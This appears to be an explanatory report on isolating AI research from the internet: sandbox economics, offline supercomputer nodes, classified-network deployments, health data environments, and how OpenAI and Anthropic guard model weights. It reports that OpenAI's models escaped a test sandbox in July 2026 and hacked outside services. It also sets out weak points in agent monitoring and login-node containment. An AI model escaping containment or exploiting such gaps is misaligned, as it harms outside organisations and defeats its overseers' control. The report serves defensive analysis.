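A year earlier, the entry on searching and browsing would have been more doubtful. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training or for "most evaluation". In a post on X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI said its models could still learn to browse, search and use applications on a cached version of the web. OpenAI has a commercial reason to get this right, since it sells agents that browse, but after a string of incidents it also has a reason to sound confident. As UNN notes, nobody outside the company yet knows how well the method works compared with training on the open internet.

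Some tests may need an internet connection. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a debate about this among people who test models for hacking ability. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing firm Irregular, and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav argued that a test can measure a model's abilities only if it comes as close as possible to the actual threat. Real networks have old software, forgotten accounts and odd configurations that the builders of a replica may not think to include.

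This is a reasonable point about measurement, but it doesn't show that the targets must belong to strangers. A tester could rent ordinary servers, set them up as a careless company might, and get much of the realism without harming anyone. Lahav's firm also had a stake in the question, because its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet during some evaluations. Cybersecurity generally has an older habit of isolating tests, the reverse of the habit in AI research. According to Insurance Journal, technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to keep malicious software and other programs under test from causing collateral damage.

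Even where a replacement exists, somebody has to set it up and maintain it. At a large company, the work of running a mirror or a tracking server can benefit thousands of researchers, but a university group of five would have to give the job to a student, who would then have less time for research.

### Who pays for isolation, and who benefits

The team that isolates its systems bears most of the resulting expense and delay. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of workloads for Astra, then its most advanced upcoming model, remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. The company gave priority to safety and alignment work, so researchers on other projects presumably waited longer. Monitoring models more closely also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated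 that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models.

Much of the benefit of a stronger sandbox goes to outsiders. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that the company did not name. A stronger sandbox would have protected these organizations, but they had no say in its design. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a decision causes to people who take no part in it.

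Suppose that isolating its models would cost a company *C*, spare it an expected harm *P*, and spare outsiders a harm *E*. A company that considers only its own interest will isolate its models when *P* is greater than *C*, but isolation is worthwhile for everyone together when *P* + *E* is greater than *C*. If *C* lies between *P* and *P* + *E*, the company leaves its models connected even though isolating them would be better overall.

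The gap can widen when nobody traces damage to the company that caused it, because the company then pays little for it. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that there may be victims nobody knows about. Competition can also widen the gap, because a company that accepts a delay alone can lose its place, while none would if every competitor accepted the same delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the security benefits of separating data centers from the internet would justify the burden on a company that did it alone.

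A similar conflict can arise inside a company. A research group that moves to a stricter environment loses time on its own project, while the benefit is avoiding an accident, possibly in another group's work. If the company rewards group leaders for results, they have a reason to ask for exceptions.

One objection is that poor security also hurts the company itself. Stolen weights could let a competitor use a model that was expensive to train, so *P* may be large even for a company that doesn't care about harm to outsiders. There is some evidence that companies respond to this risk. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its internal security against corporate espionage, and had moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. Dataconomy's account of the same report says that OpenAI isolated proprietary technology in offline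 computer systems and adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy, under which connections normally need explicit approval. OpenAI evidently accepted the inconvenience of offline machines to protect its own secrets.

Fear of theft leads companies to protect model weights and valuable secrets. A test sandbox normally holds neither, so they have much less reason to seal it. Theft also doesn't always involve copying files. DeepSeek allegedly trained its model on ChatGPT's output, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI could not have prevented this by disconnecting its researchers from the internet, because ChatGPT has to answer its users.

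The objection has become stronger since July 2026, because breaking into other companies' systems also harmed OpenAI. It paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Once harm to outsiders leads to lost training time and public criticism, some of *E* becomes part of *P*. The incentive argument is therefore better at explaining why companies were slow to isolate their models than at explaining what they did after the incidents.

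Most academic researchers have little to gain from isolating their machines from the internet. A group that studies a published model has no weights to keep secret, since anyone can download them, and it gets no credit for protecting other people's servers. Its members also want others to use their code and data, which is easiest if everything is online.

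## Where is AI work kept off the internet, and for what reasons?

Supercomputing centers, governments with classified networks and institutions that hold confidential records isolate their machines to very different degrees. On most supercomputers, a researcher can download a file from the web just before starting a job. Somebody may have to carry the same file into the building to get it onto a classified network.

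### Login nodes and compute nodes

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast internal network. Users connect from their own machines to a login node, which *Supercomputing Building Blocks* describes as a shared machine where people write code, prepare their jobs and launch them. The *beginner guide* from NERSC, an American national computing center, compares a login node to the entryway of a house, where there is room to hang up a coat but not to cook. The compute nodes do the heavy calculation, and a program called a scheduler decides which job gets which nodes and when. Many systems also have transfer nodes for moving large files.

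All the nodes usually share storage, so the compute nodes can immediately read a file that reaches a login node. This lets a center train models on compute nodes that have no internet access.

One reason to block internet access is security. An intruder who steals a student's password can do less with thousands of powerful processors if those processors can't send data out or attack other networks. Another reason is efficiency. If a job runs on 500 nodes and each downloads its own copy of a 14-gigabyte model, the center downloads 7 terabytes while its most expensive chips sit idle. Downloading one copy to shared storage takes 14 gigabytes. In *Taming Your Offline HPC Environment*, the blogger Stargazer ZJ (2025) described a workplace cluster whose compute nodes were offline, and called this understandable for both cybersecurity and scalability.

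Machines can have limited internet access even when nobody has decided to block it. According to *cluster networking*, from the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, the school's rules generally allow outbound connections, including model downloads from Hugging Face, but these downloads often fail. Most of the nodes have private network addresses, which work only inside an organization, and the school doesn't run the translation service or proxy that would carry their traffic to the wider internet. IPv6, a newer address format, might have provided a way around the problem, but some popular sites don't have IPv6 addresses.

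### What different centers allow

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the SuperCloud system's compute nodes have no internet access, but its login nodes do. According to MIT SuperCloud's *Using the Download Partition*, users should install packages and copy code from a login node before they start a job. For large datasets, they can request through the scheduler a group of transfer nodes with internet access.

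The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) forbids connections from its MareNostrum 5 cluster to the outside world "for security reasons", according to the cluster's user guide, *MareNostrum 5*, so users have to start every transfer from their own computers. The guide also lists two other login nodes that have outbound internet access. Only BSC staff may use them, and only from the center's internal network or through a virtual private network, an encrypted link into it.

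The University of Manchester allows internet access from the compute nodes of its shared cluster. Its *Proxy (for web downloads)* tells users to do large downloads inside jobs, which run on those nodes. Users once had to send such traffic through a proxy, but the university withdrew it in June 2023 because users no longer needed it. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, appears to allow internet access too, since a sample script in its *Hugging Face Models* downloads a model as an ordinary job on nodes without GPUs.

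Stargazer ZJ wrote that most clusters have offline compute nodes. This may well be right, but it is one user's impression, and these examples show that a researcher can't assume a given cluster's nodes are offline.

### A training job on an offline node

Suppose a researcher wants to adapt Zephyr-7B-beta, a small published language model that the University of Alberta's *Large Language Models (LLMs)* uses as its download example. The model has roughly 7 billion parameters and takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. On a system with rules like SuperCloud's, the work goes as follows.

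1. The researcher connects to a login node, copies the training code from GitHub and installs the libraries it needs.
2. Still on the login node, the researcher downloads the model to the shared storage. If the training data are large, the researcher fetches them through the transfer nodes.
3. The researcher sets the model library to use only local copies. Otherwise it may try to check Hugging Face for a newer version, and the job may stop when the connection fails.
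4. The researcher submits the job, which waits in a queue until enough compute nodes are free. The nodes then read the model and data from shared storage and write their results back to it.
5. The experiment-tracking program, also in offline mode, saves its charts and error rates as files. The researcher uploads these from the login node, either after the job ends or from time to time while it runs.

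The researcher loses little except convenience. A forgotten file may mean another wait in the queue, but nobody has to approve the download.

On MareNostrum 5, the first two steps have to happen elsewhere. The researcher downloads the model to a laptop and then uploads it to one of BSC's transfer machines. At 100 megabits per second, a 14-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to download and another 19 to upload. The researcher also can't update the code from GitHub on the cluster and has to copy each new version from the laptop.

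Stargazer ZJ used "air-gapped" loosely to describe offline compute nodes that share storage with online machines and that users control over the internet. Even MareNostrum 5 accepts incoming connections from anywhere in the world, so an intruder with a valid account could copy files from it without entering the building.

### Commercial models on classified networks

Classified networks are separated from the internet much more thoroughly, and for years this kept the best commercial models off them. These models normally run on their makers' servers, which a computer on a classified network can't contact, so the government has to bring the models onto the classified network.

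In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, installed OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and GPU chips. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, describes how OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed security and the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. Scientists at Los Alamos and the country's other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, type questions to o3 at their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT, but over a closed system with no connection to the wider internet.

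Venado had previously served open science, including work on materials, disease and the electricity grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said in August 2025 that it had always planned to move the machine to a secure network, where Venado would now support national security research such as the study of how plutonium ages. The move cut off several scientific projects still under way, according to Vox. This was a major reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

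A model on a closed network also goes out of date. In its announcement, the laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. The weapons scientists would have to wait for another delivery to use the newer model, which was already available to anyone with a web browser. They don't seem to have minded much, as Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the system.

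Microsoft built a service for American intelligence agencies in 2024 that runs GPT-4 in a cloud separated from the public internet. The model could read files that analysts gave it but did not learn from them, which reduced the risk that one analyst's secrets would turn up in answers to another. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which customers can run without a connection to Google, and has offered its Gemini models on it since 2025.

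Both companies are also part of a larger American military program. In May 2026, the War Department (the current name of the US Department of Defense) published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced deals to deploy AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the department intended the systems to combine data and support decisions in complex operations. The deals cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a term Breaking Defense (2026) describes as semi-official. Some of the companies' models may not have been running there yet, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were on contract while others were still finalizing the details.

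Anthropic was missing from the list, although its models were already on the military's classified systems. The company wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused, and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change had taken about half a year, while an ordinary business can often switch to another company's model in days. The military's contracts and testing probably explain part of the difference. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single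 model.

OpenAI delivers its models to the Pentagon differently from how it delivered o3 to Los Alamos. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the models run only in the cloud under this agreement. OpenAI manages the safety systems around them, including programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and its engineers with security clearances support the government's work. So a closed network can keep out the public internet and still depend on the supplier's staff to run and update the service.

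Government users can also face restrictions unrelated to classification. On GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, users couldn't build agents, connect their own programs to the models or use AI inside their email. One official who complained about the platform told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate and doesn't measure how much an air gap slows work, but it suggests that people get much less done when an institution gives them a capable model but few ways to connect it to their work.

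### Training behind the fence

In nearly all of these cases, the company trained the model on its own machines and the government only runs it. The nuclear laboratories also want to train models themselves, because commercial models often answer their specialized questions poorly. Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified datasets.

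Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built together. The three can't easily share their data with each other, so they used federated learning, which trains one model on data held in several places. Each laboratory starts with the same weights and trains its copy on its own data for one round. The laboratories then exchange the updated weights, and the software averages them into a single model. If a weight is 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Los Alamos and 0.4 at Livermore after a round, a simple average gives 0.3, and all three start the next round with that value.

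The documents never leave the laboratory that owns them, but the model's weights do. A large language model sometimes memorizes passages from its training data, so sharing its weights may reveal part of a secret document. The laboratories signed a joint memorandum to govern how they manage data and transfer weights.

The published account shows that the laboratories can train a shared model across three sites and that they intend to use the method on classified data. It doesn't say whether the prototype was trained on such data, and it isn't evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model on a classified network, which would require far more computing power.

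### Health records

Some hospitals and health services let outside researchers study patient records but don't want them to take the data away. Many of these now use a secure research environment, also called a trusted research environment, where researchers can analyze records but can't download them.

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. The team first applies to the organization responsible for the records, which decides whether the project is justified and the researchers are suitably trained. The organization then prepares a dataset without names and addresses. Removing these isn't enough to make the records anonymous, because a rare disease, a date of birth and a small town may together identify one person.

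The researchers log in from their own laptops through a remote desktop, which sends the laptop only a picture of the screen. The records and programs stay on the secure servers. The environment blocks copying and pasting to the laptop, and programs inside it can't open websites or send email. The laptop can therefore stay online while the records are kept off the internet. If the team needs another software library or a published model, it asks the operator to bring it in or uses an internal collection of approved software.

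When the team has a result, it submits the file for review. The reviewer looks for anything that could reveal information about an individual, such as a table cell that covers only two patients. Results that look harmless separately can also reveal this information when compared. If one table shows 1,204 patients with a disease in a county, and another shows 1,203 after leaving out a single village, anyone can work out that one villager has the disease. The reviewer may ask the team to round the numbers or combine groups before releasing the file.

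Trained models are harder to review than tables of averages, because nobody can look through 100 million weights and see whether they encode a patient's history. A reviewer may run tests that try to extract training records from the model, but a model can pass them and still contain patient data. A cautious operator may therefore release only the model's accuracy scores and keep the weights on the isolated system. This protects patients but stops other hospitals from using the model or checking it on their own records.

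Some environments don't let researchers see the records at all. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on general practitioners' records, write their code against made-up data. The platform then runs the code on the real records and releases summary results after a check.

Technology companies use some of the same methods for data about their users. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs a research platform for outside academics. Facebook's *Download machine learning models* lists the published models that researchers may bring into the platform for tasks such as translation. They download these with Meta's own tool and can't simply fetch a model that isn't on the list.

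### The cases compared

| Case | What the operator isolates | From whom or what | Who approves transfers | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT SuperCloud | Compute nodes | Direct connections to the internet | Nobody approves each file; users fetch their own | Planning downloads before the job |
| MareNostrum 5 | Outgoing connections from the whole cluster, except for some staff | Outside computers | Nobody approves each file; users send and collect their own | An extra transfer through the user's machine |
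| University of Manchester's cluster | Little; jobs can download from the web | Not applicable | Nobody | Almost none |
| Venado | The computer and its network | Foreign spies and anyone without clearance | The laboratory, under government security rules | Open science lost the machine; models age |
| Pentagon's classified networks | Military data and the models that process them | Foreign spies and anyone without clearance | The department, under its security rules | Possibly slower changes of model or supplier |
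| Secure environment for health records | Patient records | The public, and the researchers' own computers | The data holder's reviewers | Waiting for review; trained models may have to stay inside |
| Meta's research platform | Data about users | Researchers' own computers and unapproved software | Meta | A limited choice of models |

In the health and Meta cases, the barrier separates the data from the people working on them. A weapons scientist with the right clearance may read the secret documents and go home, since the laboratory relies on vetting and criminal law as well as the network. A health researcher normally hasn't been vetted that way, so the operator checks each result instead.

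### Fear of theft, or fear of the model?

The published rules for isolating these systems don't depend on what the AI can do, which suggests that operators didn't write them out of fear of AI. If they had, the rules would probably limit an autonomous agent more tightly than a program that sorts photographs. MIT SuperCloud's compute nodes are offline whether they run a weather simulation or a language model, and a health service protects a spreadsheet of patient data whether or not anybody plans to train a model on it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a secure network to work on weapons data, and had planned to do so from the start.

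The laboratory's staff also gave Vox little sign that they worried about losing control of the model. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of its National Security AI Office, said of the chance that AI might cause a global catastrophe, "We don't talk about it." He thought most of his colleagues had no estimate of that chance either. In its announcement, Los Alamos does list guardrails against biological threats among Venado's research subjects and says it has worked with OpenAI on AI safety, but it doesn't give either as a reason for the closed network.

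The evidence is weaker for supercomputing centers, which seldom explain their network rules in more than a few words. BSC's "security reasons" could include preventing programs on its machine from attacking other people's computers. People contain AI agents for a similar reason, though supercomputing centers usually worry about a human intruder who has taken over an account. Secrecy, privacy and system management still explain nearly all of these cases better than fear of the model does. They also better explain the draft air-gap standard for AI companies, which aims mainly to stop states from stealing weights.

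OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a partial exception, because it limits where models can run based on what they might do there. The company refused to put its models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field, because the military could use such devices in autonomous weapons. Its stated concern was how people would use the models, not that the models might act against people's wishes.

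AI work is kept entirely off the internet only in some testing and training, through the British AI Security Institute's evaluation tools, Beam's training sandboxes, and the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in October 2026.

A network built to keep secrets would only partly contain a misbehaving model. An agent on Venado's network couldn't attack outside websites, but it would be close to some of the most sensitive data in the world. Los Alamos keeps part of its nuclear data on magnetic tapes, off any accessible network, which would limit the damage from a rogue program as well as from a spy. On an ordinary supercomputer, the weak point would be the login node. If the center lets jobs connect back to that node, an agent that found its owner's login key could connect to it and from there reach the internet.

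## How do the leading AI companies protect their research systems from theft?

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their model weights mainly with methods that other security-conscious companies already use. They check who is logging in, give each employee as little access as the job requires, and require a second person to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also uses a less common measure, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a very large file would take a long time to steal. Both companies have published long lists of controls, but outsiders have published almost nothing about how well these controls work.

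Anthropic has been fairly specific about which thieves it expects to stop. In May 2025 it released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Some of the safeguards restrict the answers users can get, and the rest protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without those restrictions.

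According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these measures should protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. ASL-3 does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, the roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders who have or can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. It covers roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's SL3, but RAND also expects an SL3 system to resist insiders with real access.

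### From a stolen password to the weights

Suppose a criminal group sends an Anthropic researcher a link to a fake login page, and the researcher types in a password. The criminals still need the researcher's hardware security key, a small device that works only at the real site's address, so the fake page can't use it. They might try malicious software instead, but Anthropic's laptops run only programs on an approved list. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program, such as the web browser, may get past this restriction, and Anthropic claims only that the list and the company's detection software block less sophisticated malware.

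The criminals could also steal a session token, the temporary credential that keeps a user logged in. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Only company-managed, explicitly approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The criminals would therefore have to work through the researcher's own laptop, with little time before the login expires.

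Employees cannot read the weights with a laptop alone. To get access, they have to use a physical key, state a reason and get a second person's authorization at that moment, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had argued for this two-person rule in 2023, comparing it to a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys.

Requiring a second person to approve access to model weights protects them less if that person stops reading requests carefully, which may happen when they approve ordinary ones every week. Anthropic has seen this with a different kind of approval, in which employees check commands that Claude proposes to run on their computers. The company found that these reviews were poor at catching harmful commands, even simply disguised ones, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for weights are presumably rarer,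 so approvers may take more care with them.

Even if the criminals get approval, they still have to move the file. Anthropic's cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control, and the company divides its networks so that an intruder in a less sensitive part can't easily reach the rest. The last obstacle is the limit on outgoing data.

Instead of attacking a laptop, a thief could tamper with software that Anthropic uses. The company scans the outside libraries its programs depend on and verifies packages before using them. For its most sensitive code, it requires extra reviews and a cryptographic signature on every change, so an intruder can't quietly insert code under someone else's name. Claude helps with the routine reviews, because relying on human reviewers alone would slow the engineers down.

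Anthropic also has to protect copies of Claude held by other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and versions for American national security agencies run in Amazon's secret and top secret clouds. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including tests by simulated attackers, protection against insiders and rules for approving model deployments.

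### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

In June 2024, OpenAI published a description of the clusters on which it trains frontier models. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a program called Kubernetes assigned containers to machines and limited what each container could do. Microsoft's login service required further proof of identity when a login looked risky. OpenAI stored passwords and other credentials in a separate service that released them only to authorized people and programs, so a thief who copied a researcher's code would not automatically get the passwords it used.

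OpenAI used an allowlist to control outgoing connections from these clusters. Stolen data could leave through any approved destination, so OpenAI kept the list short by using private links to services where it could. For some higher-risk tasks, it added gVisor, which sits between a container and the core of the operating system and handles many of the container's requests itself. This gives malicious code in the container less direct access to the core, which it would need to attack.

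OpenAI employees requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, which used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest suitable permission. This helps because an employee who can't find the right permission among hundreds will often ask for a broad one, and anyone who later steals the account gets that broad access too. GPT-4 could suggest the wrong permission, but people still made the decision.

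OpenAI said that research sometimes required exceptions to its rules, and that it used other controls to compensate. A year later, Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the things it still had to reduce. Neither company says how many exceptions it allows. A single forgotten exception can let a thief in, even if the rule holds everywhere else.

| Measure | Attack it addresses | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 |
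|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stolen passwords | Extra checks on risky logins | Hardware keys; hourly logins for privileged accounts |
| Limited privileges | Misuse of one compromised account | Narrow permissions; sensitive ones expire | Access according to an employee's role |
| Approval by other people | A dishonest employee or stolen account | Required for storage that holds weights | Required for access to weights |
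| Limits on outgoing traffic | Copying weights to an outside computer | A short list of permitted destinations | A limit on the rate of transfer |
| Review of code changes | Sabotage through software | Several people approve infrastructure changes | Extra reviews and signed changes for sensitive code |
| Monitoring | Intruders who get past the other controls | In place, but details withheld | Central logs, automatic alerts and decoys |

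The decoys in the last row, also called honeypots, might be servers or files with tempting names. Employees have no reason to use them, so anyone who accesses one is probably an intruder.

OpenAI's account is more than two years old. The company has since said it is raising security standards where it trains and evaluates models, so some of these details have probably changed.

### What the 2025 report on OpenAI establishes

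OpenAI's measures against espionage included stricter vetting of staff. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, dates the first of the measures to the summer of 2024. The Financial Times reported on them in July 2025, relying on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

OpenAI has a policy called "information tenting" that limits who may know about a project. While the company was developing its reasoning model o1 under the code name Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Some found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told a newspaper. The company later refined the policy. Tenting protects research ideas, which network controls do little to contain, but it also keeps useful ideas from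 colleagues on other projects.

OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scanners for some office areas and increased security at its data centers. It had hired Dane Stuckey from the data firm Palantir as its head of information security, and the retired general Paul Nakasone had joined its board.

The report is much vaguer about the offline computers. McKay writes that OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on machines that never connect to the internet, while Futurism described the company's computers in general as cut off. Futurism's broader description can't be literally true, because ChatGPT runs on connected machines, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out to the internet from its research systems. McKay doesn't specify what "technology" means, which could be finished weights, source code or written descriptions of training methods, or say whether researchers ran experiments on the offline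 machines or only stored things there. A secret training method has to be copied to a training cluster before anyone can use it, so storing it offline protects it only part of the time.

The rule of denying outside connections by default also predated 2025, since OpenAI had described it for its research clusters a year earlier. The newspaper's sources may have meant that the company had extended the rule to office computers, or they may have been describing the old rule. The report is good evidence that OpenAI restricted information inside the company and had some offline machines, but it gives little indication of how much of the company's research was offline.

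### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data as one of more than 100 security controls, and in May 2025 it called them preliminary. It hasn't published the actual limits, but the effect of any limit is easy to calculate. A byte is eight bits, so a file of *S* bytes leaves at *r* bits per second in

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds.

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. A thief would need about 2.2 hours to copy that much data out at one gigabit per second, or about nine days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the table also includes a four-terabyte file.

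| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 4 TB | Share of 1 TB gone after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8.9 hours | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.7 days | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 37 days | 11% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 370 days | 1% |

The last column matters because a thief generally can't run a model with only 11% of its weights. The limit gives the security team time to notice an unusual transfer and block it, but if nobody is monitoring transfers, the thief can copy all the weights in nine days.

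A capable thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the model first. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number but still work reasonably well with the weights rounded to four bits. Rounding would shrink a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send at ten megabits per second. The thief would need enough computing power inside the network to do the conversion, and using it might attract attention. A thief with ten separate connections out of the network, each limited to ten megabits per second, could send the original file in 22 hours, so the company has to limit the total rate as well as the rate of each connection.

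A limit on outgoing data must also leave room for legitimate traffic. If a serving system produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second for all its customers, at about four bytes each, the answers alone take up 32 megabits per second, so a limit of ten megabits per second would cut customers off. At 32 megabits per second, a thief who could use the whole connection would need 2.9 days to copy a terabyte. A research cluster doesn't have to send answers to customers, but its users may send out other large files. This may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so sharply about the value of such limits.

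The limit also does not affect someone who copies the weights onto a drive inside the building, which takes 33 minutes per terabyte at 500 megabytes per second. It does almost nothing to protect research ideas either, because a written description of a training method is a tiny file.

Anthropic says that setting the limits also made suspicious transfers easier to spot, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights unnoticed becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who already has deep access to its systems. It has also said that it may eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and it regards the limits as preparation for that.

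### Encryption and hardware

Encryption makes the data on a stolen disk unreadable without the key, and it protects model weights as they travel between machines. But a chip normally has to work with the decrypted weights, so an intruder who controls the machine while the model is running may be able to read them from memory.

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* summarizes the plans, which included extending trusted computing to AI chips. A chip would have to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and unaltered before receiving the key to the weights, so someone who copied the encrypted weights to other chips would not get the key. OpenAI also proposed better separation between customers who share hardware, and audits designed for AI systems. These were all plans for future work.

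Anthropic considered something similar in February 2026, when it listed several candidates for ambitious security research (preserved in *Previous goals*, 2026). One was to study whether every stage of its model development could use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a machine processes it. Another was a trial in which everyone, including its own researchers, would use models only through an interface and never handle the raw weights. The company chose two other projects: a simulated high-security research environment and a method of checking which weights produced a given answer.

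The second project guards against sabotage more than theft. An intruder who secretly altered a model could influence everyone who relied on it, so Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers came from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all traffic between its internal systems that carries model output. The signatures have so far caught one extremely rare and harmless error.

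Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted suppliers and securely destroys old storage devices. In October 2026 it added physical security for data centers to its goals because it is building more data centers of its own.

### Watching the AI agents on staff computers

Coding agents have many of the same permissions as the employees who use them, so a thief who takes over an agent could use it much like a stolen account. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes how the company monitored its agents. For more than 90% of employees, another Claude model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, along with the steps that led to them. The checking model raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A smaller model removed common false alarms, and other software summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

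In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks designed to be subtle, and 98% to 100% of two smaller sets. It also caught all five of the real transcripts that testers altered to include an attack. Anthropic did not test the smaller model that discards false alarms. If that model wrongly dismisses a real attack, no human sees it. The designers built the system to catch misbehavior by the agents themselves rather than outside thieves, whose methods might look different.

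Anthropic found no action in real use that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage it was worried about. By January 2027, it aims to make its monitoring much broader by keeping a central record of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search that record for suspicious behavior by people or models.

### Anthropic's promises under its 2026 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks. Anthropic explains that the original 2023 version called for stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of the weights, if a model exceeded certain capability levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that the company also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

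The February 2026 rewrite changed this approach. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of dated security goals, which it describes in the policy as "not hard commitments but rather public goals." It promises to grade its own progress openly. Missing a deadline would therefore cause the company some embarrassment but wouldn't require it to stop anything. Anthropic also plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for relevant models at least as rigorous as they are now, though it says it can't guarantee they will work against future attackers.

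The main security goal in Anthropic's (2026) roadmap is to complete, by July 1, 2027, a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect its weights and training. Counting improvements is an awkward way to measure security, which the company itself says depends on the weakest link. If it finished 90 of 100 improvements but left the ten gaps most useful to thieves, it would meet the goal and still be vulnerable. The company has a good reason to redact parts of the roadmap, since a full list of missing protections would help attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can read the complete version.

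Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of its high-security research environment, which simulates isolated networks on a small scale, by mid-May 2026. It moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It largely met the new deadline with a working prototype, but put little effort into the physical security in the original plan. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

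### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind argued that their value depends on other developers adopting them too. They don't mean that the company's own systems had reached either level.

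Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, ties security to a model's level of risk. At a high level, Meta would restrict the model to a core research team. At a critical level, it would stop development, limit access to a few experts, and protect the model as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial qualification leaves Meta considerable room for judgment. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so the framework matters most for those it keeps to itself.

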